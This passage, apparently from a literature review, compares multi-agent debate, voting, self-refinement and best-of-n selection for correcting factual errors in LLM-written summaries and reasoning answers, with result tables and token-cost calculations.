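Much of the recipe's lead on MediaSum seems to come from which model writes the critiques. With the same detectors and one copy of GPT-4o as the rewriter, the score was 79.6 when two copies of GPT-4o wrote the critiques and 82.1 when two copies of Claude did. On MeetingBank, switching to Claude added only 0.1 points. A single copy of Claude might have done nearly as well as two, since it found the right error exactly as often in the realistic critique test.

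The recipe didn't get GPT-4's highest grade on either dataset. On MediaSum, the three pipelines that critique and rewrite without detection got the highest grade, 4.5. On MeetingBank, the recipe got 3.9 and the other three-step pipelines got 4.0.

The MiniCheck scores are at least more trustworthy here than in the study by Wadhwa and colleagues, because MiniCheck wasn't used to choose which sentences to correct. But people never compared the pipelines. The researchers graded 25 of the recipe's summaries only to check GPT-4's grades, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.46 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They decided against a larger human evaluation because it would cost too much and they considered crowd workers unreliable.

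The comparison also lacks a budget-matched control. The recipe uses two agents wherever the simplest pipeline uses one, and makes further calls for debate and selection. A single copy of GPT-4o might have closed some of the gap if it had written several versions and picked the best.

A smaller test on long answers to questions suggests that the source document matters for mixed-model debate. When 100 answers came with supporting documents, the full recipe raised the MiniCheck score from 76.7 to 82.0, compared with 80.1 for GPT-4o alone and 79.1 for two copies of GPT-4o. Without documents, GPT-4o alone raised a different factuality score from 62.8 to 71.9, while the recipe reached 70.2, the lowest of the four three-step pipelines.

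### Debate about feedback

An older test by Kim and colleagues compared debate directly with self-refinement, though on explanations of fact-checks rather than summaries, and with GPT-3.5. In a sample of 20 explanations, their debate system, MADR, left about half as many errors as self-refinement. But the human annotators counted errors using the same list of error types that one of the debaters had received, which may have given debate an advantage.

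Automatic grades for all 445 claims were much less clear. GPT-4 Turbo graded the explanations from 1 to 5 in four ways, judging either single sentences or the whole text, with or without the list of error types.

| Method | Sentences, no list | Sentences, with list | Whole text, no list | Whole text, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 4.87 | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Self-refinement | 4.70 | 4.86 | 4.89 | 4.81 |
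| Debate | 4.82 | 4.99 | 4.88 | 4.97 |

Debate had the best grade only when the grader used the list. All the grades were close to 5, even though people found errors in most of the explanations they read. The correlation between the grades and the human judgments was at most 0.15. The study by Wan and colleagues also relies on automatic scores, so its results call for caution too, although the correlation there was higher.

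MADR did badly in a later test on chatbot replies. In *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems*, Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues (2025) compared it with other correction methods on three sets of 100 conversations each, mostly using Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini judged how well the replies used the facts supplied, on a scale from 0 to 1. The replies scored 0.42, 0.52 and 0.49 before correction and 0.28, 0.46 and 0.32 after MADR. Their overall quality also fell.

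Kim and colleagues designed MADR to explain fact-checks, so it may suit chat poorly. Jeong and colleagues got better results with a planner that decides which specialists should revise a reply. The three specialists check facts, fit with the user's profile, and coherence. They revise in turn instead of debating.

*What's Wrong?* (2024) introduced a set of 200 meeting summaries with errors marked by people. Its best results on finding errors came from using several model instances. Another instance then rewrote each summary, and quality improved strongly when that instance could read explanations of the errors. Like the results of Wan and colleagues, this suggests using extra agents to find errors and leaving the rewriting to one.

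### A jury for news summaries

Xie and Ni use two models as a jury, which votes on each claim without any discussion. Their system, called MECV, works as follows:

1. Qwen-Plus extracts up to ten factual claims from the summary.
2. The system collects the first 2,000 characters of the source document, three Wikipedia introductions and five web search results for each claim.
3. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.
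4. If the average is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus corrects the claim with as few changes as possible.
5. The process repeats until no claim is above 0.5, or for at most three rounds.

On 100 news summaries from SummEdits, 57 of them with planted errors, the system raised the factuality grade from 81 to 82 out of 100. Xie and Ni emphasise the comparison with RARR, which scored 22 points lower than the system when using Bing search and 15 points lower when using the original article.

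The RARR results come from the earlier study by Vladika and colleagues, which used 819 summaries. The two studies' grades probably aren't comparable. If they were, the results would mean that RARR made the summaries far worse even when it had the original article. Qwen-Plus both corrected and graded the MECV summaries.

Most of the planted errors evidently survived. On the 57 summaries that contained them, the grade rose from 67 to 69, and a separate contradiction score fell only from 72 to 69. The system left the 43 faithful summaries unchanged, which is useful but also expected if it rarely edits anything.

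When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen-Plus, the system made no edits. Xie and Ni present the similar scores of the two versions as a sign of robustness, but the scores could equally mean that the Qwen version barely changed the summaries.

The human ratings look better, but they are hard to reconcile with so few edits. Three raters compared 50 summaries before and after correction, and average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. Unchanged summaries should get the same rating both times, so the whole increase has to come from the edited ones. If the system had edited ten of the 50, their ratings would have had to rise by an average of 1.8 points, which is a lot for a change of a few words.

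### Systems without a faithfulness comparison

Several other studies use more than one agent to write or correct summaries, but they don't show whether debate makes summaries more faithful than self-refinement does. *Multi-LLM Text Summarization* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini to summarise long scientific papers and government reports. Either both models vote for the best summary or one of them acts as judge. If the vote is split or the judge isn't confident, the models read each other's summaries and write new ones.

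Fang and colleagues scored the results by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary, which is a weak measure of faithfulness. For example, "The council approved the bus-lane plan on 3 May" shares nearly every word with a reference that says "discussed" instead of "approved".

On scientific papers, the best single model had a word-overlap score of 0.217, and one round of voting by two models raised it to 0.339. In one round, the models can only choose between finished texts, so such a large jump probably comes more from how the single-model summaries were put together, for example their length, than from good choices. Allowing up to three rounds reduced the score to 0.313 and used 2.9 times as many tokens. Adding a third model didn't help either.

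*A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (Shen and Guo, 2026) measures faithfulness with FactCC, an automatic checker. In the paper's system, an expert and an editor ask a writer questions about its summary, and an evaluator keeps the better version after each revision. The results on 300 long scientific documents depended on the model. The table compares a single prompt with the full system on papers from arXiv and PubMed.

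| Model | arXiv: single prompt | arXiv: full system | PubMed: single prompt | PubMed: full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 60.7 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 34.3 | 35.7 |

Shen and Guo suspect that the 70B model lost precision because of their limited computing resources. The small model's single-prompt results are identical on both sets for every reported measure, which looks like a copying error. They didn't test self-refinement, so the gains don't show that the extra roles were necessary.

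The same is true of *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026), which corrects clinical summaries with one agent that detects unsupported sentences and another that fixes them. In a human evaluation, 23 people rated the severity of hallucinations from 1 to 5. Average ratings fell from 3.7–4.1 for the drafts to about 2 for the corrected versions. But everyone rated the same three pairs of summaries, and the researchers used drafts that already contained hallucinations. The result shows that the system can repair a bad draft, but not how often it would improve a typical one.

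Raising a MiniCheck score doesn't require a second language model. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) had one model write several summaries, then used a program to pick sentences from all of them, favouring those that were relevant and well supported by the source and avoiding repetition. On a set of news stories that each combine several articles, Llama 3 8B's MiniCheck score rose from 60.5 to 83.2. Scores on TofuEval also rose.

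The program already chooses sentences by an automatic factuality score, so evaluating it with similar scores probably overstates the improvement. Its summaries also shared less wording with the reference summaries, and human raters found them slightly less coherent, though more consistent with the source. Still, Wan and colleagues didn't compare their recipe with a method like this, so selecting from one model's drafts might match much of what their agents achieved.

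## What does discussion add for its cost?

In a debate, several agents each give an answer, read each other's arguments, and have a chance to revise. A single model can also generate several answers or revise its own, so what debate adds is the exchange of arguments. Researchers test what this exchange adds by comparing debate with simpler methods that use the same number of answers or rounds.

Almost all of these tests use questions with short answers, mainly maths problems and multiple-choice exams, and most use small models. They don't measure the faithfulness of summaries, so they are only indirect evidence about whether these methods correct factual errors in summaries.

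### What voting adds

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, even though no agent has read another's answer. With five agents, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

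Voting can also lower accuracy. If three agents are each right 40% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a standard formula for this. If the mistakes of n agents have a correlation of ρ, the agents are worth about this many independent ones:

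n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

With a correlation of 0.5 between agents, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent agents, ten are equivalent to 1.8, and no number is equivalent to more than two.

### What discussion does to the average agent

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) modeled mathematically what happens when agents read each other's answers. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent counts the answers it has read, including its own, and adds these counts to its weights.

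Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so each answers correctly 70% of the time. After one round, each agent has read three answers, and its two weights total 13.

| Right answers among the three | How often this happens | Agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 10/13 = 76.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
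| 0 | 2.7% | 7/13 = 53.8% |

Averaged over these four cases, the agent's chance of being right is still 70%, because discussion helps in some debates and hurts in others, and the effects cancel out. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The majority vote's accuracy falls slightly in this example, from 78.4% to 78.0%, because the agents have all read the same answers and are now more likely to be wrong together.

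The result assumes that the possible answers form a fixed set. It also assumes that agents only count answers, so a careful proof has no more influence than a guess, and that each agent reads answers from peers that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Discussion raises the agents' average chance of being right if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and lowers it if they are less persuasive. A weak agent can also gain by reading stronger peers, although Choi and colleagues prove that a measure of the whole group's belief stays level even then.

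Right answers may well be more persuasive when agents are checking a summary, because an agent can quote the source and its peers can look up the quotation. This helps only if they do look it up, and we can't infer from the model whether they will.

Choi and colleagues had five agents either vote on their first answers or debate. On seven tests, five copies of the small model Qwen2.5 7B averaged 76.9% with voting, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. Most of the gap between voting and two-round debate comes from one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods scored about the same on the other six tests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B support voting more clearly. Voting averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.3% for two rounds of debate, and scored higher on five of the seven tests.

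The researchers also tested preventing agents from changing a right answer, which is possible only if the answer is already known. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above voting. A practical version, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority, reached only 75.2%. For summaries, a reliable detector might have a similar effect by protecting sentences that the source supports.

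Choi and colleagues also ran a small test on summaries of news stories. The best agent's word overlap with a reference summary was 27.6 out of 100 without debate and between 26.9 and 28.3 after one to three rounds, though these scores are weak evidence about faithfulness.

### Revising alone or with peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of revising from the effect of reading peers. They used teams of ten copies of one model. Every agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice, and the team's final answer was the one that most agents gave. The teams differed in what their agents read before revising:

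- In debate, each agent read its own last answer and the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
- In the unrelated-text control, the nine pieces of reasoning came from other problems.
- In self-correction, each agent read only its own last answer.

The maths test replaced the numbers in school problems with large, unusual ones. The exam test used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and accounting. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the number of tokens debate used divided by the number self-correction used.

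| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| Maths, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 2.2 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 3.3 |
| Exam, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 2.8 |
| Exam, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 2.2 |
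| Exam, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 2.7 |

Debate never beat self-correction here, although Llama's scores were lower with debate by margins small enough to be chance. Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction (the paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 2.1). Most of the extra tokens were input. On each maths problem, the Qwen agents processed 15,812 input tokens in debate and 3,060 in self-correction, but generated about 2,400 tokens either way.

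Qwen did better on maths after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated texts were coherent reasoning, so the agents may have learned something useful from them. Still, irrelevant arguments helped as much as the peers' arguments or more, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the content of what the peers wrote.

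For Ministral on maths, and for a reasoning model tested separately, the researchers also report the team's vote before any revision, so the gain can be roughly split between its sources.

| Test and model | One answer | Vote of ten | Vote after self-correction | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 27.7 | 48.3 | 20.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 70.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
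| Exam, Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 85.0 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |

For Ministral, voting added 3 points and revising alone added another 20.6, while debate left the team with a lower score than the first vote. Debate beat self-correction in only one case in these tables, Qwen3's exam result, and only by three questions out of 100.

Some of the benefit of revising probably comes from the extra reasoning it allows, since the first prompt limited agents to four lines. A single Qwen2.5 agent with room to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% on the exam test using 619 tokens. Ten agents used 6,170 tokens to reach the same score by self-correction, and debate used 17,401 tokens to reach 60.7%.

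### Conformity and lost answers

When agents agree after a debate, they may have found the right answer or merely copied each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the previous round's majority answer. That figure overstates conformity because it includes agents that already held that answer.

On maths, Llama agents agreed with each other more after debate than after self-correction, but their answers were slightly less accurate. After debate, 67.6% of agents gave their team's most common answer, compared with 46.5% after self-correction.

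Ministral agents agreed less after debate than after self-correction, and those with a correct maths answer abandoned it 70% of the time. The long prompts seem to have confused them. Qwen2.5 agents abandoned correct maths answers 6.9% of the time in debate and 6.2% of the time in self-correction, so reading their peers' responses did little direct harm of this kind.

A vote can also discard a right answer. On the maths problems, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer at the end of the debate 53.0% of the time, but the team chose it only 20.7% of the time, a gap of 32.3 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute such gaps to conformity. But on the exam questions, the gap was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models (41.7 points compared with 24.3 for Llama). With ten agents choosing among four options, at least one will often be right by luck.

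The change over time is stronger evidence that discussion made agents abandon right answers. Before debate or self-correction, at least one of Ministral's agents was right on 57.0% of the maths problems. That share fell to 53.0% after debate but rose to 67.0% after self-correction.

Showing each agent fewer peers saves money. When Qwen2.5 agents saw two peers instead of nine, their maths score rose from 58.8% to 59.7%, and the number of tokens fell from 18,240 to 8,251.

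### The first exchange and wrong messages

Most of the benefit of debate comes from the first exchange. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran ten mixed teams of small models for up to five rounds. Average accuracy was 84.6% when the agents only voted on their first answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and about the same after further exchanges. Across the study, agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%. Agents debating the faithfulness of summaries also settled most labels before or during the first exchange.

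One wrong message can be enough to mislead an agent. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, describe a maths problem on which one agent was right at first, read a peer's wrong solution, and then gave a wrong answer itself. They model an agent's chance of being right after reading N wrong answers as:

e^(−αN)

The number α measures how easily wrong answers mislead an agent. In an example with three agents, each is right 70% of the time at first and counts its own answer among those it reads. If each wrong answer multiplies an agent's chance of being right by 0.9, the agent will be right about 91% of the time in the next round. If each wrong answer halves that chance, the agent will be right 61% of the time. Accuracy stays at 70% when the multiplier is about 0.63.

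This model favors debate, because in it an agent that reads no wrong answers is always right. But it shows how much the outcome of debate depends on an agent's ability to resist bad messages, which Choi and colleagues' model leaves out.

Tian and colleagues suggest having agents judge the previous round's answers and hide those that seem wrong. They found that this generally beat ordinary debate on maths and language tests. However, the method depends on agents being able to spot errors, and they may lack that ability when correcting summaries.

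Some models mostly keep their initial answers when they discuss a question with other models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied committees of two or three recent models discussing 50 opinion questions. The agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when the instructions were friendly, and in 10% to 19% when they were hostile. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent ended with the option it had chosen at the start. This suggests that "I agree" in a transcript is a poor sign that an agent has changed its answer. Agents may change their answers more often when they can check a fact against a source document, which they can't do with opinion questions.

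### When the final text invents agreement

If an aggregator writes the final summary, it can introduce an error that no agent made. Suppose one agent writes that the council approved the bus-lane plan and another writes that it postponed the vote. To combine these, the aggregator might write that the council "backed the plan in principle", which the source doesn't support.

*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) looked for this problem in 90 simulated debates of a crisis committee. One model summarised each debate, and another checked each sentence of the summary against the debate record. On average, the record supported only 28.8% of the sentences when the conflict was severe and 18.3% when it was mild. After a repair loop that showed the summarising model which sentences had failed, the averages rose to 61.7% and 58.6%. Most summaries still fell short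 of the required 95%, and the system replaced them with a report of the disagreement.

The experiment made invented agreement likely, since the prompt pushed the writer towards consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. The checker that guided the repairs also supplied the scores, which probably inflates the improvement. But the prompt isn't far from an instruction to "combine these summaries into one", so an aggregator for summaries should at least have the option of leaving out a disputed statement.

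The choice of checker mattered too. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and checked the texts, it accepted unsupported compromises 85.6% of the time. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as checker, the system rejected 63.3% of the outputs from debates where no compromise was possible.

### Debate against equal budgets

Three agents that each answer once and then revise twice produce nine answers, so Ferreira and colleagues compared this kind of debate with a vote over nine independent answers. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for 23 open models.

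| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the tests, but it didn't beat a vote among nine answers. The only significant difference between debate and voting was on the common-sense test, where voting did better. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long because its agents reread their peers' answers.

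Mixing models didn't change this. Across 80 mixed teams, debate scored 1.04 points lower on average than a vote over answers from the same models. Giving the agents different characters lowered accuracy, although it had helped in the exam test by Du and colleagues.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Long debates sometimes filled the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can handle at once), leaving no room for an answer, and the scoring program counted the empty replies as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points, but the gap fell to 0.06 when the researchers reran the affected tests with larger windows.

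Their closest test to summarisation was writing biographies of computer scientists. Judges compared the claims with reference articles. Of the claims they could check, 54.6% were correct in single biographies, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% across nine independent biographies. But the judges pooled the claims from all nine, and a reader needs one text, so the result doesn't show that choosing one of the nine would beat debate.

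Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, let each method write at most 960 tokens per question. They tested two small models on school maths and on questions that require several facts. Debate was the best of three methods in only one of the four combinations of model and task, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with debate, 40.3% with three votes and 39.7% with one answer. Debate also wrote far more tokens than voting on those questions, so its higher score may come from the extra writing.

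Starting a debate only when the first answers differ might save money. Hu and colleagues tried this, debating only when all three answers were different, and gained 1.3 and 1.7 points over the best single method, which could be due to chance. They report that 66% of the cases where debate helped began with a unanimous wrong vote, but in their detailed figures for Llama, only 17 of the 47 cases (36%) did. The share reaches 66% only if you include two-to-one splits. Even 36% is a large share of correctable errors to miss by stopping at the first agreement, as some debates about summaries do.

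### Why equal-budget studies disagree

Not all the studies define an equal budget the same way. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave each method the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers, but didn't count the tokens that the agents read. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for four models on two question sets in which each question requires several facts.

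| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

The single agent did better except at the smallest token budget, which was too small for useful reasoning. Debate was still the most consistently strong of the five multi-agent methods in the study. It would have looked worse if Tran and Kiela had counted the tokens that agents read.

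They also offer a theoretical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that other agents derive from C. A theorem called the data processing inequality then states that:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The messages in a debate can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from. For a summary, the source document already contains everything needed to check it, so a peer's message adds no information about the answer beyond what the document contains.

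But the theorem compares what an ideal reader could learn. Models make errors in summaries because they aren't ideal readers, so a message that points to the right line could still help. Tran and Kiela found some evidence for this kind of exception. A single agent won when they replaced 30% of the tokens in the text with random ones, but several agents working in sequence won at 70%. They didn't run this test with debate, and few source documents are that garbled.

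*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result. The study estimated the computing time of 34 configurations and looked for the Pareto-optimal ones, which no other configuration beats on both accuracy and computing time. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% on 1,000 exam questions when it answered each question once. With up to about 20 times as much computing, the best voting configuration reached 68.7% and the best debate configuration 70.0%. Every version of self-refinement scored below 64.3%, despite using more computing than a single answer.

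The best debate had four agents and two rounds, and adding agents improved accuracy more reliably than adding rounds. A related method, mixture-of-agents, did better still, at 71.4%. In this method, several agents answer, another layer of agents combines their answers, and a final agent writes the result.

Debate beats voting by only 1.3 points, and with 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Debate also has two settings to adjust, the number of agents and the number of rounds, while voting has one. Picking the best result from more configurations gives debate a slight advantage.

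Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite with their token-budget theory. They assume that reading and thinking share one window of W tokens. If the question takes q tokens, each peer's message takes m, and the fixed instructions take c, an agent in a debate of n agents has this much room to think:

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

In a 2,000-token context window, a 200-token question and 100 tokens of instructions leave an agent working alone with 1,700 tokens for thinking. In a debate of five, each agent also has to read four 300-token messages from the others, which leaves 500. Self-refinement similarly reduces the room for thinking, because the model has to read its own previous draft, and it doesn't get the benefit of a vote.

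Across five small models and four tests, voting without discussion matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, counting ties and tiny differences. Voting was significantly better in 57% of settings and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. The gap was 42 points with windows of 1,200 tokens but less than one point with windows of 6,000.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the disagreement by the separate context that Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent, which meant that reading peers' answers didn't reduce the space left for reasoning. In both studies, then, discussion works best when agents have plenty of context space. When models summarise a long document, the source fills most of the context window and the peers' short summaries add little, so limited space is a weaker objection to debate. Having to process the source repeatedly is a bigger drawback.

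### Drawing several summaries and keeping one

A simple majority vote doesn't work on summaries, so the fair control is to have one model write several summaries, check each against the source, and keep the best-supported one. Researchers often call this best-of-n.

How much you gain by drafting several summaries and keeping one that passes a check depends on the checker. Suppose that 60% of a model's summaries are faithful, and that a checker passes 80% of the faithful ones and 30% of the unfaithful ones. With three independent drafts, at least one is faithful 93.6% of the time. But if you keep a draft that passes, or any draft when none does, your final summary is faithful only about 77% of the time. Drawing more drafts can't raise this above 80%, because one in five of the summaries that pass is unfaithful. With a real model the gain would be smaller, since its drafts tend to share mistakes.

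The results on summaries are encouraging but incomplete. MiniCheck beat Wan and colleagues' debating agents at choosing from large sets of candidates, and Wang, Wang and Xu reported a probably overstated gain from selecting sentences across several drafts. Neither experiment compared its method with a complete debate of equal cost.

### The cost of correcting one summary

Take a source document of 8,000 tokens, and suppose that every summary and every piece of feedback is 200 tokens long. Leaving out the instructions, self-refinement with a draft and two rounds requires the model to read:

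- Draft: 8,000
- First feedback: 8,000 + 200 = 8,200
- First rewrite: 8,000 + 200 + 200 = 8,400
- Second feedback: 8,200
- Second rewrite: 8,400

The total is 41,200 tokens if each rewrite uses only the latest summary and feedback. Including the whole history, as in the original *Self-Refine*, adds another 400 tokens.

In a debate, three agents write drafts and then revise them in two rounds, reading the source and all three summaries each time:

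- Three drafts: 3 × 8,000 = 24,000
- First round: 3 × (8,000 + 3 × 200) = 25,800
- Second round: 25,800

Debate uses 75,600 tokens in total, about 1.8 times as many as self-refinement. The agents read the source document nine times between them, which accounts for 72,000 of those tokens. Having a model choose among the three final summaries would add 8,600 tokens.

Caching can greatly reduce the cost. If several prompts begin with the same text, a provider can store its processed form and charge less for reusing it. The source must therefore come before any instructions that differ between steps. The last column of the table assumes that a reused source token costs a tenth as much as a new one, and gives the total as an equivalent number of new tokens. Actual discounts vary.

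| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Reading cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement, two rounds | 5 | 41,200 | 1,000 | 12,400 |
| Best of four drafts | 5 | 40,800 | about 800 | 12,000 |
| Debate, three copies of one model | 9 | 75,600 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Debate, three different models | 9 | 75,600 | 1,800 | 32,400 |
| Best of nine drafts | 10 | 81,800 | about 1,800 | 17,000 |

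Self-refinement costs 12,400. The model processes the source once at full price (8,000) and reuses it four times at a tenth of that price (4 × 800 = 3,200), and the summaries and feedback add 1,200. Same-model debate costs 18,000, with 8,000 for the first reading, 8 × 800 = 6,400 for the other readings and 3,600 for the summaries.

Different models can't share a cache, so each of the three has to process the source at full price. That costs 24,000, and the six later readings and the summaries add 8,400. Caching therefore reduces the cost of same-model debate to about 1.5 times that of self-refinement but raises the ratio for mixed-model debate to 2.6. But mixed-model debate detected errors in summaries better than same-model debate did.

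The best-of-n rows include one call in which a model reads the source and all the drafts and picks one. Best-of-four uses about the same budget as two rounds of self-refinement, and best-of-nine uses about the same budget as a same-model debate with a final choice, so they would be suitable controls for those methods.

The table leaves out thinking tokens, which can easily outnumber the 200 tokens of a summary. If every call used 2,000 of them, self-refinement would generate 10,000 extra tokens and debate 18,000, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. However, a debate that stops when the agents agree may end before its last round. Debate can also finish sooner than self-refinement, because its three agents can work at the same time and wait for each other only twice, while self-refinement makes its five calls one after another.

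## How does the strength of the models change the result?

A strong model makes fewer errors than a weak one, so there are fewer to correct. But it is also better at using feedback and ignoring bad advice, so it isn't obvious whether strong or weak models gain more from debate or self-refinement.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, describes the balance with a simple formula. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability a, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability b. If a share p of the agents' answers are right, one round changes that share by:

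(1 − p) × a − p × b

Whether discussion helps depends on the agents' starting accuracy (p), the share of wrong answers they correct (a), and the share of right answers they abandon (b). Discussion raises accuracy when p is below a / (a + b) and lowers it when p is above. If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%, so agents that start at 60% improve to 66%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. But a stronger model probably abandons fewer right answers. If b is only 2% and a is still 30%, the threshold rises to about 94%, and agents that start at 90% improve slightly, to about 91%.

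The same arithmetic applies to correcting summaries, where most sentences are faithful from the start. If 90 of 100 sentences are faithful, a method that fixes five of the other ten but damages five of the faithful ones (one in 18) leaves the number of unfaithful sentences unchanged.

Two studies have examined whether adding agents helps less as models get stronger, though neither included summaries. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and agent arrangements. Extra agents brought diminishing returns once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. However, the study used only six sets of tasks, and the effect of adding agents ranged from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% on a planning task. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) studied customer-service agents. Its results were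 inconclusive on whether the benefit shrinks as models improve, but a single agent was the better choice at every level of model strength.

Weak models can also make their answers worse when they refine them alone. Lee and colleagues measured the share of criteria that each answer met on the general problems in RefineBench. Over five turns without feedback, that share fell from 17.9% to 11.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.0% to 29.1% for the 70B version and from 37.1% to 34.1% for the 405B version.

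### Four models on clinical text

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared four models of very different strength: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3 32B and the small Llama 3.2 3B. They turned off the models' reasoning modes. Each model worked in four systems:

- Single model: one agent answers alone.
- Panel: three specialists answer, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
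- Debate: three agents debate for two rounds, and an aggregator writes the final answer.
- Hierarchy: a form of mixture-of-agents, with three agents that propose answers, three that improve on them and an aggregator.

All the agents in a system were copies of the same model.

The systems were tested on three tasks of 200 items each. In the first, they answered medical exam questions. In the second, they answered questions about a patient's discharge notes. In the third, they looked for unsupported statements in discharge summaries, which is the detection step of a correction method. None of the tasks involved writing a summary.

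The systems also had to explain their answers, and Jang and colleagues counted hallucinations in these explanations. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, split each explanation into claims and checked them against the patient's records or, for exam questions, against an expert's explanation and medical reference texts. The judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators, but about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

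The multi-agent systems beat the single model on the task itself in 23 of 36 comparisons. On the search for unsupported statements, for example, GPT-5.4-mini's best score rose from 0.415 as a single model to 0.497 in a multi-agent system, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms.

The explanations didn't improve in the same way. The hallucination rate clearly fell in four of the 36 comparisons, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, spread over the other three models. It didn't clearly change in the other 24. Chance alone would produce about two clear differences, so most of the 12 changes are probably real.

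Choosing a better model mattered much more than choosing a different system. On the exam questions, when the models were used alone, GPT-5.4-mini hallucinated in 15.3% of its claims and Llama in 29.7%. No system changed either model's rate by more than about five percentage points.

Sometimes one kind of error replaced another. With DeepSeek on the exam questions, the panel reduced the share of claims that contradicted the references from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that could not be confirmed or refuted from the references rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Unaided self-refinement had a similar effect on the discharge instructions that Seethakantha and colleagues studied.

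### More agents or a better aggregator

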